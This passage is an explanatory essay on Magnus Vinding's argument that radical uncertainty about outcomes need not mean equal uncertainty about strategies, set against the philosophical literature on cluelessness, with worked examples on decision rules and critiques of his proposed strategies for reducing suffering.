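# Magnus Vinding on uncertainty about outcomes and uncertainty about strategies

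## The essay and the problem of cluelessness

Magnus Vinding writes on suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give special weight to preventing suffering. In 2020 he co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, whose mission is to reduce severe suffering among all sentient beings. Sentientism's profile page, *Magnus Vinding*, lists seven of his books, including *Suffering-Focused Ethics* and *Reasoned Politics*. On 7 September 2022 he published a short essay, *Radical uncertainty about outcomes need not imply (similarly) radical uncertainty about strategies*, on his website. He argues that nobody can say in any detail how the future will unfold, and that the uncertainty is vast over long timescales, but that people need not be just as uncertain about which strategies would serve their aims.

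The argument depends on distinguishing outcome uncertainty, which is not knowing how events will unfold, from strategic uncertainty, which is not knowing which course of action best serves one's aim. A chess player cannot predict the position twenty moves ahead but still knows not to give pieces away for nothing.

Vinding accepts that uncertainty about outcomes and uncertainty about strategies tend to grow together. Someone who cares about all sentient beings over very long spans of time should expect more of both than someone who wants to win a game. Even with the broader goal, he thinks, strategic uncertainty is still smaller than outcome uncertainty. That claim alone doesn't give anyone something to act on, but he also makes a stronger one. He thinks it plausible that people can identify at least some reasonably robust strategies, which tend to help across many different ways events could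 go, and he proposes three for reducing suffering.

That version is subject to an older problem that philosophers call "cluelessness", which means having no justified view on which of two actions has better consequences overall, counting everyone affected at any time.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

James Lenman gave the problem its best-known form in a 2000 paper, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness". He argued against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009), a handout for an ethics course, breaks his argument into premises. Many actions affect which people will come to exist. Everything those people and their descendants do then counts among the consequences, so the foreseeable effects are a tiny part of the whole. If rightness depends on all the consequences,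 nobody can tell whether most morally important acts are right. Lenman argued that consequentialists would even have to call it nearly inscrutable whether Hitler acted wrongly in initiating the Holocaust. It plainly is not inscrutable, so Lenman rejected consequentialism.

Mogensen's working paper *Maximal cluelessness* (2019; published in *The Philosophical Quarterly* in 2021) illustrates the worry with a story that a priest in Passau told about his predecessor, Johann Kühberger. Kühberger said that he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when they were both boys.

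Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), shows why the distant effects of an action do not fade away. Suppose you stop to help an old lady across the road. You and she delay or hurry other people by a few seconds, and some of those people will conceive a child that day. A few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is born. The number of people whose identities are changed then grows with each generation.

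We also cannot assume that the good and bad effects cancel out, a point Greaves supports with the mathematics of random walks. If *n* independent steps are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, the expected distance of their sum from zero grows in proportion to the square root of *n*. It is about 8 after 100 steps and about 80 after 10,000. A long series of unforeseen effects will therefore probably have a large net effect, but nobody knows whether it will be good or bad.

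Greaves answers by looking at expected value, in which each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability. For any story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which refusing to help her does. The two deserve equal credence, so they cancel in expectation, even though the actual effects will not cancel. She calls this *simple cluelessness* and considers it harmless.

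Lenman had anticipated the move and objected to the principle of indifference behind it, under which two possibilities get equal probability if your evidence favours neither. Without restrictions, the principle leads to contradictions. If someone is about to draw a book from a shelf, the probability that it is red is one half when the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/*n* when they are *n* colours. Greaves grants the contradiction but thinks some restricted form of the principle must be right, since ordinary medical statistics would fail without one. Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

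Greaves does find *complex cluelessness* threatening. In these cases, there are reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one action would tend to be substantially better than those of the alternative, and reasons to think the opposite, with no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators count the young children whose deaths the nets prevent, but not the effect on population. Children who survive go on to have children of their own, but lower child mortality also changes how many children parents choose to have. Even if the population grows on balance, there are serious arguments that this is good and serious arguments that it is bad. Unlike the dictator stories, these arguments are not symmetrical, so the principle of indifference does not apply.

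Greaves is tentative about how serious the problem is. Decisions about which job to accept or whether to have children have the same structure, and most people make them without feeling paralysed.

### Imprecise credences and the small-improvement test

To describe complex cluelessness more exactly, Greaves suggests that a rational person may need imprecise credences, which are degrees of belief given as a range or a set of probability functions instead of one number. The set contains every function that is admissible given the evidence. An action then has an expected value for each function, so the rule "choose the highest expected value" no longer determines which action to choose.

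Mogensen considers a replacement called the maximality rule. One action is better than another only if its expected value is higher on every admissible function, and an action is permissible as long as no alternative is better in this sense. He applies the rule to a choice between two charities. Make-A-Wish Foundation grants "wish experiences" to seriously ill children at about $7,500 each. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation saves the life of a child under five for about $4,500. Long-run effects make the comparison difficult. On some estimates of how many people could ever live, even a minute change in the risk of human extinction outweighs everything else, and nobody knows which donation raises that risk and which lowers it. Mogensen concludes that an impartial donor who follows the rule need not prefer either charity to the other.

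For example, an action might have an expected value of +3 on one admissible probability function and −2 on another, while doing nothing has an expected value of 0 on both.

| Option | First function | Second function | Compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action | +3 | −2 | Incomparable |
| The action, improved by 0.5 | +3.5 | −1.5 | Incomparable |
| The action, improved by 2.5 | +5.5 | +0.5 | Better |

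The action is not better than doing nothing, because it does worse on the second function, and it is not worse, because it does better on the first. The two options are not equally good either. If they were, improving the action by 0.5 would make it better than doing nothing, but the improved action still does worse on the second function, so neither option is better. Philosophers call such options *incomparable*. The action would have to improve by more than 2 to do better on both functions.

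Under incomparability, anyone looking for a robust strategy needs a consideration large enough to make one strategy better than its rival on every admissible function. One more modest consideration in its favour is not enough.

Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, does not accept the first step. Lewis holds that a person can consider a very complicated topic, give a precise best guess and say that they are deeply uncertain, without false precision. In the example, if someone gives the first function a weight of *w*, the overall expected value of acting is 3*w* − 2(1 − *w*), or 5*w* − 2, so acting is better than doing nothing whenever *w* is above 0.4. On Lewis's view, the person should choose a weight and act on it, while admitting that it might easily change. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, replies that the problem with a precise weight is that it is arbitrary.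 A weight of 0.45 favours acting and 0.35 favours doing nothing, and if the evidence supports neither over the other, choosing one adds no information about the consequences.

The maximality rule also has awkward results, including one that Mogensen credits to the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose your credence that it will rain tomorrow ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and costs you $10 if it rains. Another pays $15 if it rains and costs you $10 if it stays dry. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But each bet, considered alone, has a positive expected value at one end of your range and a negative one at the other, so the rule allows you to decline each in turn and gain nothing.

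Mogensen concludes only that nobody can dismiss this rule, since he knows of no rival that is better all things considered. He also concedes that he cannot prove that a rational donor's credences must be spread widely enough to make the two charities incomparable. He relies largely on intuition for that claim, so a reader who does not share the intuition need not accept the rest of the argument.

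### Unawareness

Since 2025 the debate has turned increasingly to a different ground for cluelessness, *unawareness*, which Anthony DiGiovanni developed in a series of essays that year. We are unaware in this sense when many possible consequences of an action have not occurred to us, or have occurred to us only in vague outline. Christian Tarsney and colleagues, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, borrow an example from Robert Nozick, in which neolithic people try to work out their effects on twenty-first-century society. Those people would have lacked the concepts even to ask the important questions. In more ordinary cases, a possibility may never have occurred to someone, or they may have thought hard about it years ago and fail to recall it when deciding.

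The bednet donor knows about population growth but cannot tell how to weigh it. With unawareness, people leave out considerations entirely because they don't know of them. Unawareness is therefore one source of complex cluelessness, and careful weighing cannot easily remove it.

DiGiovanni argues from three premises. The first is that to prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need some reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value; seeming good as a rule of thumb is not enough. The second is that if our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no such reason in either direction. The third is that our understanding of total consequences is that coarse for every pair of actions. Together, these premises imply that nobody has an impartial justification for preferring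 any action to any other. DiGiovanni describes himself as relatively confused about the standard set by the first premise and about his case against simply going with one's best guess.

### Where Vinding's argument fits

Vinding never uses the word "clueless" in the essay, and he cites none of the literature on cluelessness. He argues against inferring from vast uncertainty about outcomes that we are equally uncertain about strategies. Cluelessness is a different claim, that it is indeterminate whether an action's overall effect is better or worse than the alternative's.

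Writers on cluelessness do not need the inference, and some reject it. Tarsney and colleagues state in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that uncertainty about consequences does not imply uncertainty about what to do. Their example is the philosopher Frank Jackson's case of a doctor with three drugs. The first will partly relieve her patient's complaint. Of the other two, one would cure it completely and one would kill the patient, but she cannot tell which is which. She knows she should prescribe the first drug, even though she does not know which of the three would turn out best.

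Greaves makes the related point in a footnote that comparing two actions requires only the difference between their expected values, not the value of each. Suppose the value of the whole future could lie anywhere between minus a million and plus a million, and an action adds 1 wherever it lies. Outcome uncertainty is then enormous, but there is no strategic uncertainty. In the worked example above, by contrast, the expected advantage of acting ranges only from −2 to +3, yet the options are still incomparable.

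Vinding is therefore right that the inference fails, but its failure does not solve the problem of cluelessness. His weaker claim does not help much either, because a person can be far less uncertain about strategies than about outcomes and still not know whether a strategy does good or harm. To answer the problem, he needs the stronger claim that some strategies are better across the whole range of admissible views.

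Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, had already defended a similar view in reply to Lenman. She argued on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and that people have good reason to adopt strategies based on those patterns. Tarsney and colleagues think that the long-term effects of a procedure may sometimes be easier to predict if people apply it repeatedly, or if everyone does, than if someone applies it once. They also ask whether we might be equally clueless about which procedures do well, since we get so little feedback on very long-term results.

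The essay has received little visible attention in this debate. Buhler (2025), in *A list of resources on Cluelessness*, collects dozens of writings on both sides, including Burch-Brown's and Lewis's, but omits it. DiGiovanni's table of published critiques does not mention Vinding, although it includes a similar objection from a critic named Ngo, that bounded agents face similar difficulties in everyday problems without being clueless about them. DiGiovanni's reply therefore addresses reasoning like Vinding's without naming the essay. The wider debate remains active. In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can, held a *Cluelessness Critiques Week* devoted to DiGiovanni's series, and one of the essays it published, *A note against the maximality rule*, criticized the decision rule itself.

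## Does what works in chess and other projects carry over to helping all sentient beings?

Vinding defends his stronger claim by analogy with games and ordinary projects. Experienced chess players know many rules of thumb that improve their chances in a wide range of positions. Politicians cannot predict how a campaign will unfold, but they usually know some strategies that will help. Athletes can be fairly confident about what makes a good game plan. Companies cannot forecast their markets in detail, but they do better if they hire good people and keep customers satisfied. Engineers starting a large project expect unforeseen problems, but they generally get it built. Vinding adds that the same is true of cooperative projects, including those between parties with different aims.

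His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In chess, elections, sport, business and engineering, people cannot predict in detail how events will unfold, but they can identify strategies that make success more likely.
2. The same pattern appears in almost every kind of competition and project.
3. A pattern this common on small scales probably holds on larger scales too.
4. Therefore, people who want to help all sentient beings can probably identify some reasonably robust strategies.

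The argument depends most on its third premise, and Vinding himself raises the objection that winning a game is a narrow aim, very different from serving the interests of all sentient beings. He calls this a fair point but gives two replies. First, a pattern found in so many smaller endeavours should extend to larger ones. Second, many video games could be made arbitrarily large without changing the most promising strategies, which are to accumulate resources, gain insight and strengthen your position. He thinks similar strategies are robust for many real-world goals on virtually any scale.

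Vinding's first reply extends a pattern in which people are less uncertain about strategies than about outcomes, so it supports only his weaker, fallback claim and not the stronger one he needs.

The second reply has a different weakness. More resources still help in a larger video game because its rules and scoring stay the same, but moving from a local aim to an impartial one changes what counts as success. Economic growth may count as a success for a town, for example, but if richer people eat more meat, it also adds to the suffering of farmed animals. Someone who counts those animals needs to reconsider whether growth is good.

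### A toy contest

An invented contest shows when the inference from small to large works. Suppose it lasts 100 rounds and you succeed if you win at least 51. There are 2^100 possible sequences, about 1.3 × 10^30, and nobody could guess which will occur. But with a strategy that gives you a 60% chance of winning each round, you will succeed about 97% of the time. With a 50% chance per round, you would succeed about 46% of the time rather than 50%, because the contest can end in a tie. The strategy is clearly worth using, as Vinding says of chess.

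Now suppose nobody knows whether the strategy gives a 60% or a 40% chance of winning each round. There are as many possible sequences as before, but at 40% you would win a majority only about 2% of the time, so the strategy is either much better than even odds or much worse. If you were willing to put a precise probability on the 60% figure, you should use the strategy whenever that probability was above about 46%. If your evidence supports no particular probability, using the strategy and playing at even odds are incomparable under the maximality rule.

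You are uncertain among 10^30 sequences but between only two values for the strategy, so Vinding's fallback claim easily holds here, even though you still cannot rank the options.

A strategy with a 60% chance of winning each round will almost always win a contest of 1,000 rounds, while one with a 40% chance will almost always lose. Good strategies therefore remain good at larger scales, as Vinding's video game examples suggest, but a larger scale doesn't help us identify which strategies are good.

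In an ordinary contest, you could find out how well a strategy works by playing it. Winning 60 of the first 100 rounds would be more than 3,000 times as likely with a 60% strategy as with a 40% one. Chess players, campaign managers and engineers have had feedback like this many times. All of Vinding's examples allow such feedback, but the impartial aim does not, because nobody gets to observe the total effect of an action on all sentient beings.

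### When past success is evidence

Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) generalize this objection in *Winning isn't enough*. They argue that past performance matters only as possible evidence about future performance, and that it provides such evidence only if we have some reason to think the mechanisms behind the earlier success also operate in the new problem. For example, going with your gut may be a good way to judge people's character, since human psychology gives us some reason to expect that skill, but it is a poor way to pick stocks.

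Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that even a forecaster who relies only on the record of similar cases has to decide which cases are similar, and that decision depends on beliefs about what produced the results. They do not demand a detailed model of the mechanisms. But a track record cannot be the only support for those beliefs, because we would then need a reason to trust that record. At some point, they argue, we need principles that we accept for other reasons, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses.

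They also explain why trial and error will not settle the matter. Some methods that repeatedly try strategies and favour those that have done well provably approach the best possible performance. But the proofs assume that you can observe how well you did and try again without limit. An altruist with very long-term aims sees only proxies for the results, and some mistakes may be permanent.

DiGiovanni answers Ngo's objection about everyday problems in a similar way. He argues that we can trust our judgement on a given scale if we understand the relevant mechanisms well and have consistently succeeded in similar contexts. Chess players meet both conditions, but he thinks impartial altruists meet neither, because they poorly understand what determines total welfare and have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions. In his view, cluelessness begins when a comparison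 depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details of a coarse picture. *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026), an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's essay competition on cluelessness, objects that it is unclear where that point is.

The unclear line helps Vinding somewhat, because his examples already differ in how well people understand them. An election is less predictable than a chess endgame and offers far fewer chances to practise. But campaigners still find out who won, so even his harder examples do not show how people manage when they never learn the final result.

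### An altruist in the year 1800

A more ambitious way to use history would be to look for people whose strategies turned out well even though they were unaware of important considerations. DiGiovanni calls this "meta-extrapolation". He takes his example from Tomasik's *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (2013), which describes a hypothetical effective altruist in the year 1800. This person could not have foreseen the next two centuries, but might have guessed correctly that world peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom and institutions that benefit all sides were important. Promoting these may have been close to the best option available then, and Tomasik infers that it may still be among the best today.

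This is better evidence for Vinding's conclusion than chess is, because the aim is broad and the altruist misses a great deal. DiGiovanni accepts it as evidence, but considers it weak. Over two centuries on Earth, human welfare still depended mainly on social and economic forces acting on human biology, so we would expect peace and reflection to keep their value. Welfare across the whole future may depend on quite different things, such as how civilisations colonise space.

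DiGiovanni thinks that the trend towards better outcomes over the two centuries no longer holds once we count farmed animals, because a stable and prosperous civilisation also made factory farming possible. The assessment also depends on the goal. Philosophical reflection did well for human welfare, but modern philosophy was a disaster if the goal was to save immortal souls.

Other historical cases point the opposite way. In an online question-and-answer session, Tremlett and DiGiovanni's *AMA* (2026), participant Ben West quoted an example from Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, in which medieval people trying to improve the long-term future would probably have overlooked the enormous benefits of science and might instead have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence. Another participant gave the example of gunpowder, which came from alchemists' search for eternal life.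 West finds such examples less compelling than they first appear, because research on the persistence of historical events generally finds weaker effects than people might imagine.

Neither kind of case is strong evidence, because we choose both with hindsight. To test the method, someone would have to list the strategies that thoughtful people in 1800 recommended for the long term, without knowing how they turned out, and then count how many succeeded. Tomasik's example only shows that some of the broad strategies available in 1800 look good now.

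### "Slightly better in expectation"

The argument so far has treated strategies as either robust or not. In a 2025 comment on DiGiovanni's series, Vinding suggested that this is too strict a standard. He wrote that words such as "robust" and "reliably" describe a stronger view than many of DiGiovanni's opponents hold. They could agree that no rule of thumb is outright robust and still think that some are slightly better than others in expectation.

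DiGiovanni answered that he did not think "slightly better in expectation" makes sense here, and pointed to parts of the series that he thought already addressed the view. He holds that we have no direct evidence that our intuitions about total consequences track the truth. In his view, success at near-term forecasting gives some weak support, but we have to weigh it against possible biases in which considerations occur to us, and it is unclear how. In the toy contest, a little favourable evidence might move the range for the strategy from 40–60% to 41–61%, which would still include chances on both sides of 50%. Vinding replied that his comment was mainly about wording.

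In *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, DiGiovanni had already asked why simple rules should withstand surprises at all, and considered two answers. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, had observed that following common-sense morality often seems to lead to unexpectedly good outcomes. DiGiovanni responds that this doesn't explain why a rule that succeeds at local scales should also succeed over the very long term. Mogensen and the philosopher David Thorstad had appealed partly to the statistical result that a simple rule can predict better than a complicated one that follows the noise in its data too closely. DiGiovanni thinks this result is irrelevant here because a simple rule guards against noise, while the difficulty with unknown considerations is that the model itself is wrong.

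In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Vinding (2026) developed his weaker view into a theory. He argues that one strategy can be more justified than another to some degree, even where the maximality rule finds them incomparable. If the range in the toy contest were 45–65%, he could say that the evidence leans towards the strategy. The proposal gives "slightly better" a meaning, but only if the range leans one way. In the comments on the essay, DiGiovanni expressed some sympathy with the criticism of maximality, but said that when he weighs the total consequences of two real strategies, he sees no reason to think the upper end of the range is further from zero than the lower end.

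### Unawareness as unfinished computation

In *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, West (2026) borrows from chess a way to measure how far we should trust a current best guess. He argues that much of what we call unawareness is unfinished thinking. Suppose you know that people who give up beef partly switch to eating smaller animals, and that smaller animals spend more days on factory farms for each calorie they provide. Someone then points out that a campaign against beef may increase the total number of days animals spend on factory farms. That person has only completed a calculation from facts you already knew.

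All unawareness in chess is of this kind, since unlimited computation would reveal every consequence of a move. A capture may seem to win a pawn until the player notices a pin that makes it a blunder. Chess engines cannot calculate everything, so they need a rule for when to stop. Stockfish, the leading engine, uses several, one of which depends on how often its choice of best move has changed during the search. In West's example, the choice changes from a knight move to a bishop move on the 16th round of search, so the engine keeps searching. On the 18th round, the choice changes back. By the 20th, it has held for three rounds, and the engine plays the knight move.

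West turns the idea into a formula for comparing any two actions, A and B. Let *v* be your current estimate of how much better A is than B. He assumes that a rational person cannot predict the direction of their own future revisions, because anyone who could foresee that more thought would lower an estimate should lower it now. So *v* is the expected value of your final estimate, the one you would reach after unlimited reflection. Let *R* be the expected sum of the squared changes in your estimate as you keep thinking. Under the same assumption, *R* is also the variance of the final estimate around *v*, so its square root measures how far the final estimate is likely to be from *v*.

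A flip occurs if you now prefer one action but would prefer the other after unlimited reflection. A standard result called Cantelli's inequality limits its probability:

P(flip) ≤ 1 / [1 + (|*v*| / √*R*)²]

If *v* is 3 and √*R* is 1, the limit is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If *v* is 1 and √*R* is 2, it is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%. These upper limits hold whatever the shape of the probability distribution, so the real chance may be much lower. With a normal distribution, the chance would be about 0.1% in the first case and 31% in the second. In the first case you have good reason to stop thinking and act, while in the second further thought could easily change your mind.

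The argument then depends on *R*, which West proposes to estimate from the record of past revisions. An unexpectedly large revision raises the estimate, and a long run of small ones lowers it. This works only if the largest revisions tend to come first, which West calls the key controversial claim in his argument. He defends a limited version of it, that we can predict fairly well which considerations will matter most by our own judgment. Someone choosing between two research projects will first think about how quickly each could finish and how useful its results would be. They will ask which one their friend Bob finds cooler only much later. Bob's opinion could still turn out to matter most, since he might become an influential politician in five years. West counts that as a mistake in the person's picture of the world, which his formula does not cover. He also accepts that *R* may be large.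 The formula gives no reassurance if a new consideration reverses the conclusion every day.

The model would give Vinding a way to tell when a problem resembles chess closely enough for us to act, which his analogies do not. But the formula requires a single value of *v*, and DiGiovanni denies that we have one. In the earlier example, an action is worth +3 on one admissible probability function and −2 on the other. If √*R* is 1 on both, there is at most a 10% chance that reflection would overturn the first function's verdict in favour of acting, and at most a 20% chance that it would overturn the second's verdict against. The person can be fairly sure that more thought will not change either verdict and still have no way to choose between them. West hopes that precise probabilities will seem more natural once we have limited our unawareness, but he assumes a precise expected value from the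 start.

### Are the surprises becoming rarer?

West and DiGiovanni also disagree about the record that *R* would have to come from. In the session with Tremlett and DiGiovanni, West asked for the clearest known case of a new consideration reversing a confident conclusion. DiGiovanni suggested the beef example. He guessed that many people who cared about animals had thought it clearly good to persuade others to eat less beef, and thought the opposite after learning about the switch to eating smaller animals.

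West was not convinced. He remembered discussing the problem at one of his first effective altruism conferences, and thought he had read about it in something Tomasik wrote in 2007. In his view, people may have misjudged the risk, but they were aware of it. He also had the impression that effective altruists had once talked a lot about undiscovered "crucial considerations" but had mostly stopped. Their current debates seemed to him like more precise versions of those from 2016. If he is right, revisions are getting smaller and *R* is falling.

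DiGiovanni replied that being vaguely aware of a risk is often not enough. He argued that people gave these risks too little weight because they had not worked out specifically how the harm could happen. He therefore counts such cases as evidence that more reversals are coming. Another participant doubted that we could learn much about the far future from the history of such a young movement, and West agreed that a failure to find past reversals does not rule out future ones. We would also see a decade without reversals if people had merely stopped looking. West partly acknowledged this possibility when he said that effective altruists might be bad at this kind of research.

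### Objections to the chess model, and two tests

Commenters on West's essay questioned whether chess is the right comparison. Jim Buhler asked what would have to change for the argument to fail, and whether a game in which you cannot see your opponent's pieces would be any less like our real situation. West answered that the inequality is a basic result of probability theory, so it is hard to change chess so that it no longer applies. That is true, but it does not fully answer Buhler, because a player who cannot see the opponent's pieces could finish every possible calculation and still choose a terrible move. The inequality limits how often further thought would change the player's mind, but not how often seeing the hidden pieces would.

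Pedro Afonso drew on Clifton and DiGiovanni's argument about mechanisms. Modern engines were trained on a huge number of games, so a new position usually resembles earlier ones, and they can fail spectacularly when it does not. We cannot assume that the future will resemble the past in the same way. West replied that the inequality itself does not need this assumption, but he conceded that the estimate fed into it does and that some scepticism about the estimate is warranted. In his view, the chess example shows that the method can work in practice, and it replaces a general call to suspend judgement with the question of how large *R* is relative to *v*.

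In reply to Buhler, West proposed running a chess engine with many different settings for when to stop searching, to see how much its play suffers. He said the analogy is weaker if the approach works only with a finely tuned setting, because we have no comparable experience from which to tune our own efforts to do good.

DiGiovanni has suggested a broader test, in which researchers would apply various forecasting methods in fields that differ in how often people have discovered crucial considerations, and see which methods hold up best as those discoveries become more frequent. The results would bear directly on Vinding's third premise. If some rules of thumb kept working in fields full of surprises, he would have a better reason to expect them to work on larger scales. If they all became less reliable, the analogy with chess would be much weaker. But a good result would not settle the matter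 for DiGiovanni, because he sees no reason to assume that accuracy over a few years carries over to the far future with the precision needed to escape cluelessness.

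## Three proposed strategies for reducing suffering, and whether they are robust

Vinding names three strategies for reducing suffering that seem to him "especially robust and promising". He describes each in a sentence or two but doesn't explain how it would help in an unpredictable future.

Movement and capacity building means expanding the movement of people who try to reduce suffering, giving it a healthy, lasting culture, and increasing its knowledge and resources. Nobody knows what will cause the most suffering a century from now, but a larger, richer and better-informed movement could do more about it, whatever it is. This works only if the members keep their aims, choose well when the time comes, and do no greater harm while the movement grows. DiGiovanni gives an example in which the last condition may have failed. People who warned early that advanced AI could threaten human survival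 presumably thought that raising awareness was clearly good, but the attention may have contributed to the founding of companies that now build such AI.

Promoting concern for suffering means persuading people to give more priority to preventing it, and society to spend more on relieving it. Later generations will face choices we cannot foresee, and if they care more about suffering, they are more likely to choose the option that causes less of it. But concern can spread unevenly. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, campaigners tell the public that farmed animals are intelligent. If people respond by switching from pork to chicken, total suffering may rise, as with the campaign against beef.

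Promoting cooperation means making society more able and willing to hold cooperative dialogues and reach positive-sum compromises, from which every party gains. Vinding expects these to help us avoid bad outcomes. By cooperating, people with different aims can often avoid a conflict that would leave them all worse off, whatever the conflict is about. But a compromise protects only the parties to it. Two countries that settle a dispute over meat imports might both gain while their farmers raise more animals for the larger market.

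Vinding offers almost no argument that these strategies are robust. His closest attempt is a comparison with video games, where accumulating resources and gaining insight help at any scale. This comparison supports capacity building at most, not spreading concern for suffering.

### DiGiovanni's case against capacity building

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that we cannot compare the expected value of different strategies once we account for everything we are unaware of. In the next essay of the series, he considers whether capacity building avoids this problem. Its defenders expect our successors to be wiser and richer than we are, and to know of considerations that have never occurred to us, so they think we should put those successors in a better position to act.

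DiGiovanni distinguishes "high-footprint" capacity building, which changes a lot in the world along the way, from "low-footprint" forms, which try to change as little as possible. Movement building and spreading values have a high footprint, so this part of DiGiovanni's argument applies to Vinding's second strategy and much of his first.

People defend high-footprint work by arguing that the future will go better by your standards if more of the powerful people in it share your goals. DiGiovanni replies that power takes several forms, including influence over governments, bargaining leverage, the ability of ideas to spread and protection from catastrophe, and that gaining more of one may mean losing some of another. For example, a movement that grows quickly might provoke organised opposition and end up with less influence over governments than before.

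He is most worried about off-target effects on "lock-in", meaning events that fix the course of civilisation for a very long time. A toy example of his shows how a well-aimed effort can still have an indeterminate value. Suppose civilisation could settle permanently into a good, a middling or a bad state. An intervention moves 10 percentage points of probability from the middling state to the good one, and 1 point from the middling state to the bad one. It looks like a success, since it is ten times as likely to help as to harm. Its expected value is

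0.10 × (good − middling) − 0.01 × (middling − bad).

If both gaps are 100, the result is +9, but if the first is 10 and the second is 200, the result is −1. The intervention does harm whenever the second gap is more than ten times the first, and someone who gives special weight to severe suffering may find such a gap easy to imagine. If both sets of values are admissible, the intervention is incomparable with doing nothing.

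Low-footprint capacity building includes saving money, connecting with a few influential people who have very similar priorities, and doing research that you share selectively. DiGiovanni grants that this could well help our successors find and carry out better interventions. But he asks whether it is good on balance from our present point of view, and he describes two ways it could go wrong. If you save money for later altruistic use, others may follow your example and fail to fund something urgent that would have done a lot of good. If you spend your free time looking for robust interventions, that may change which strategies you think of later and lead you to attempt something worse than you otherwise would have.

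He also argues that even successful research may not be better than doing none. Suppose that without further thought you would take an action worth +5 on one admissible probability function and −5 on another, and that after further thought you would take one worth +1 on both. The second action is good on every function, but on the first function it is 4 worse than the first action. Under maximality, you therefore have no preference for thinking first.

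DiGiovanni expects readers to see such side effects as nitpicking. He believes they seem minor only because we give special status to the consequences we intend and imagine our future selves as perfectly consistent continuations of who we are now. He later restated his core objection more generally, arguing that we understand the full consequences of any actual capacity-building strategy very coarsely, and that they very plausibly include large off-target effects on lock-in. In a discussion that compared doing good to building a house, Clifton similarly said that each time we lay a brick, we might also be knocking bricks out of another part of the house.

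Acting on a small scale doesn't remove this objection. Someone who quietly saves $1,000 will probably have little effect on lock-in, but the money will probably also do little good in the far future. If the intended benefit and the side effects shrink together, it is no clearer whether the overall effect is good or bad.

### Betting on weak evidence

One reply is that if we know almost nothing about the far future, even weak evidence for a strategy, such as past success, should be enough to favor it over the others.

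Suppose there is a 10% chance that a strategy's past success will carry over to the far future, in which case it is worth +10. If it is worth 0 otherwise, its expected value is +1, and the strategy is worth pursuing. But DiGiovanni thinks its value in the other 90% of cases is indeterminate, not 0. If admissible estimates for those cases run from −50 to +50, the expected value runs from −44 to +46. The evidence has raised both ends of the range by 1, far too little to make the whole range positive. As in the small-improvement test, a slight advantage does not settle a choice between incomparable options.

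The bet would make sense if the future were too chaotic for anyone to influence, because a wrong guess would then do no harm. But DiGiovanni thinks a wrong guess could help lock in a worse outcome.

### Justification in degrees

*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which appeared four years later, is the fullest defence of the 2022 position. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, identify Vinding as the author. He used the pseudonym "unsharp" because he had dealt with all three judges of the essay competition before and thought blind review would be fairer. The essay shared second place among 76 entries. The judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, saw promise in the winning essays but said their minds had not changed significantly.

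Vinding concedes that people endorse long-term strategies with too much confidence, and that past reversals should make us doubt whether virtually any intervention is good on balance. In the comments he accepted that capacity building very plausibly has large off-target effects, and that in this sense it is far from robust. He had called it robust in 2022, but now defends only the weaker view that it can be better to some degree.

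Vinding mainly objects to the inference that, if neither of two options is better on every admissible function, we have no impartial reason to favour either. He asks us to imagine a group of beings who face a lifetime of torture. We can do nothing, or we can take an action whose expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Under maximality, doing nothing is permissible. Vinding finds this absurd. He finds it just as strange that a tiny piece of evidence, enough to rule out the added nanosecond, would turn complete indeterminacy into a strict preference.

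He prefers to measure how far the range lies above zero. When the expected value of an action, compared with doing nothing, runs from a low end below zero to a high end above it, he defines its degree of betterness as

D = (high + low) / (high − low).

D is 1 if the whole range is above zero and −1 if it is all below. For the action from the earlier sections, with a range from −2 to +3, D is 0.2. Improving the action by 0.5 raises D to 0.4, whereas under maximality the improvement changes nothing. In the torture case, D is almost 1.

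He answers the objection about off-target effects in the same way. Suppose an action has a direct benefit of 1 on every function, and its other effects could be worth anything from −10 to +10. Then D is 0.1. If the other effects range from −100 to +100, D falls to 0.01. Larger off-target effects weaken the case for acting but never eliminate it. However, this assumes that the range of other effects is centred on zero. If it ran from −12 to +8, D would be −0.1.

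Vinding recommends betting on each strategy in proportion to how well justified it is, and his list of strategies has changed since 2022. He now puts research to improve our estimates first, along with building up flexible resources such as money and capable people. He lists stronger institutions for peaceful bargaining only as a tentative candidate for later, alongside work on making future AI systems cooperative. Spreading concern for suffering is not on the list, and he says he is less sure about high-footprint capacity building in general. It is hard to separate that from building up flexible resources, though, because attracting capable people to altruistic work looks a lot like building a movement.

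He supports the new list partly by pointing to past reversals. New considerations seem to have overturned specific large-scale interventions more often than research or saving, and research uncovered those considerations. That is some evidence for research, although people may have spent less time looking for ways that saving and research do harm. On whether our future selves will share our aims, he cites long-term studies in which people's core values stayed fairly stable relative to other people's. Those studies bear on whether savers will remain altruists, but not on how their savings will affect the rest of the world.

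### The midpoint rule and a reversal

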